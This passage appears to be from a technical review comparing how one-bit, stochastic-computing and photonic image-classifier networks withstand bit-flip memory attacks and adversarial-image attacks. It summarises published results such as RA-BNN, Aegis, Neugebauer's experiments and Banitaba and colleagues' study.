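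Most of the resistance seems to come from the one-bit activations. In another comparison on the same network, one-bit weights alone raised the number of flips needed from 28 to 89, and adding one-bit activations raised it to 1,080. With one-bit activations, a wrong weight changes a neuron's output only if it pushes the neuron's sum across the threshold. One-bit weights probably also help because a flipped weight is never larger than its neighbours, whereas flipping the leading bit of a small integer weight can make it many times larger than a typical one.

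The photonic study by Lu and colleagues supports the benefit of low precision. Without any other defence, the worst-case accuracy of VGG-8 fell to 13.5% with 8-bit weights, 59.9% with 4-bit weights, and 74.6% with one-bit weights. In the original Bit-Flip Attack experiments, by contrast, the number of flips showed no clear relation to precision between four and eight bits. Aygun and colleagues also differ, calling one-bit networks sensitive to bit flips, but they were concerned with the rate of random errors, not the number of chosen flips an attacker needs.

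Rakin, Yang and colleagues stopped their tests at 5,000 flips and regard a network that survives this many as completely defended. These flips lowered the widened ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 60.9% to 37.1%. It held up far better than the 8-bit version, which fell to 0.1% after 13 flips, but a loss of 24 points means it was only partly defended.

They chose the limit of 5,000 because an earlier Rowhammer experiment had taken about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that pace, 5,000 flips would take about seven months, and the 1,664 flips calculated above for streams would take about ten weeks. These estimates are rough because they rest on one experiment, in which the attackers had to get around strong protection. Other methods of causing faults would work at different speeds.

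In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested the RA-BNN defence against three attacks that leave most of a network's answers intact. Two plant a backdoor, and the third changes the label the network gives to a single chosen picture. They allowed each attack 50 flips, which they consider very difficult to achieve on real hardware. The single-picture attack succeeded in 57.6% of cases on an undefended VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and in 100% on the RA-BNN version.

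Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reducing weights to one bit makes networks even more vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Their results for RA-BNN, which they compared with an undefended network in 24 combinations of attack, network and image set, are more mixed. The attack succeeded more often against RA-BNN in nine combinations, less often in eleven, and always against both networks in the other four. The single-picture attack never succeeded less often against RA-BNN, but the two backdoor attacks usually did.

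The difference is probably due to how much each attack has to change. To ruin a network's overall accuracy, an attacker must change the labels it gives to thousands of pictures. Changing the label of one picture may take only a modest shift in a few sums, which 50 flips of full-range weights can produce. This objection would apply less to long streams, because 50 flips could move 256-bit weights by a total of only a fifth of one weight's range.

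RA-BNN also reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points and averaged 2.9. Yan and colleagues cite the same 2.9-point figure when they argue for a defence that leaves the network unchanged.

### Attacks on images instead of memory

Researchers have also presented stochastic computing itself as a defence against attackers. Their experiments use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network give the wrong label. The attacker changes the input but does not change the memory.

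Neugebauer tested a network with a stochastic first layer and conventional later layers. He used the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to a picture that produces a label chosen by the attacker. It computed the changes on the conventional version of the network, and he then showed the same pictures to both versions:

| Answer to the altered pictures | Fashion-MNIST, binary | Fashion-MNIST, stochastic | CIFAR-10, binary | CIFAR-10, stochastic |
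|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's label | 81.6% | 5.1% | 98.0% | 9.1% |
| Correct label | 4.7% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 20.9% |
| Another wrong label | 13.8% | 39.7% | 1.8% | 70.0% |

The stochastic layer almost always kept the attacker from getting the chosen label. On CIFAR-10, however, it put 70% of the pictures in some other wrong class. In total, 79.1% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 18% on unaltered pictures, so the attack still usually worked for an attacker who would accept any mistake. Neugebauer counts the other wrong labels as a partial success for the defence, but notes that they make the network very unreliable.

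*Fortifying Neural Networks* (Banitaba, Aygun and Najafi, 2024) reports better results with the same attack. The researchers altered the test images until the conventional networks classified none of them correctly. With stochastic multiplication in the first layer, accuracy on these images rose to as much as 79% for LeNet-5 on MNIST and 85% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. (The text gives ResNet-20's error rate as 10%, but an accuracy of 85% means 15%.) They compare their results with Neugebauer's 79.1%, although the two studies used different networks.

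Neither study adapted this attack to the stochastic layer. Banitaba and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, but they do not indicate that the attack accounted for the bit-stream arithmetic. The results therefore show that images designed to fool one network often fail to fool a slightly different one in the intended way.

The figures for LeNet-5 support this reading:

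| Stream length in the first layer | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 93% | 69% |
| 16 bits | 96% | 79% |
| 32 bits | 98% | 61% |
| 64 bits | 98% | 57% |
| 1,024 bits | 99% | 50% |

From 16 bits upwards, the protection weakens as longer streams make the arithmetic more exact and the network more like the one under attack. The streams came from fixed Sobol sequences, so unpredictability is unlikely to explain the protection. On ResNet-20, accuracy on altered pictures instead rose with stream length, from 32% at 8 bits to 85% at 256. But the network also did poorly on normal pictures when the streams were very short, with 31% accuracy at 8 bits.

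Neugebauer ran a second attack, the Boundary attack, directly on the stochastic network, using only the network's answers. The attack starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the wrong label. After 10,000 steps, it had found usable examples for 22 of 100 pictures. This is better evidence than the first test because the attack ran against the actual network. However, the attack depends on consistent answers near the border between two classes. It was designed for networks that always give the same answer to the same picture, but a stochastic network may label the same picture differently when its number generators start from a different state.

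An attack that models the stochastic layer would take more computation. The output of a circuit with memory depends on the order of the bits. In Neugebauer's example, the streams 00001111 and 10101010 have the same value, but one activation circuit turns the first into 10000000 and the second into 11111111. The attacker would therefore have to simulate individual bits and know the starting states of the generators. Neugebauer accepts that someone with this information could conceivably succeed.

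Even a strong defence against altered pictures would not protect against bit flips in stored weights. Changing a pixel by 1% of its range is comparable to the random fluctuation of a 4,096-bit stream, which has a standard deviation of about 0.8% of the range at its midpoint. Flipping the leading bit of a stored weight changes the weight by 50% of its range, more than 60 times that standard deviation, so the fluctuation cannot mask the change.

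Lu and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the weights during computation helps their photonic network withstand bit flips. They increased the noise sixfold, but accuracy after the longest attacks was between 13.5% and 21.8% and did not improve steadily as the noise grew. The heavier noise itself made the network much less accurate.
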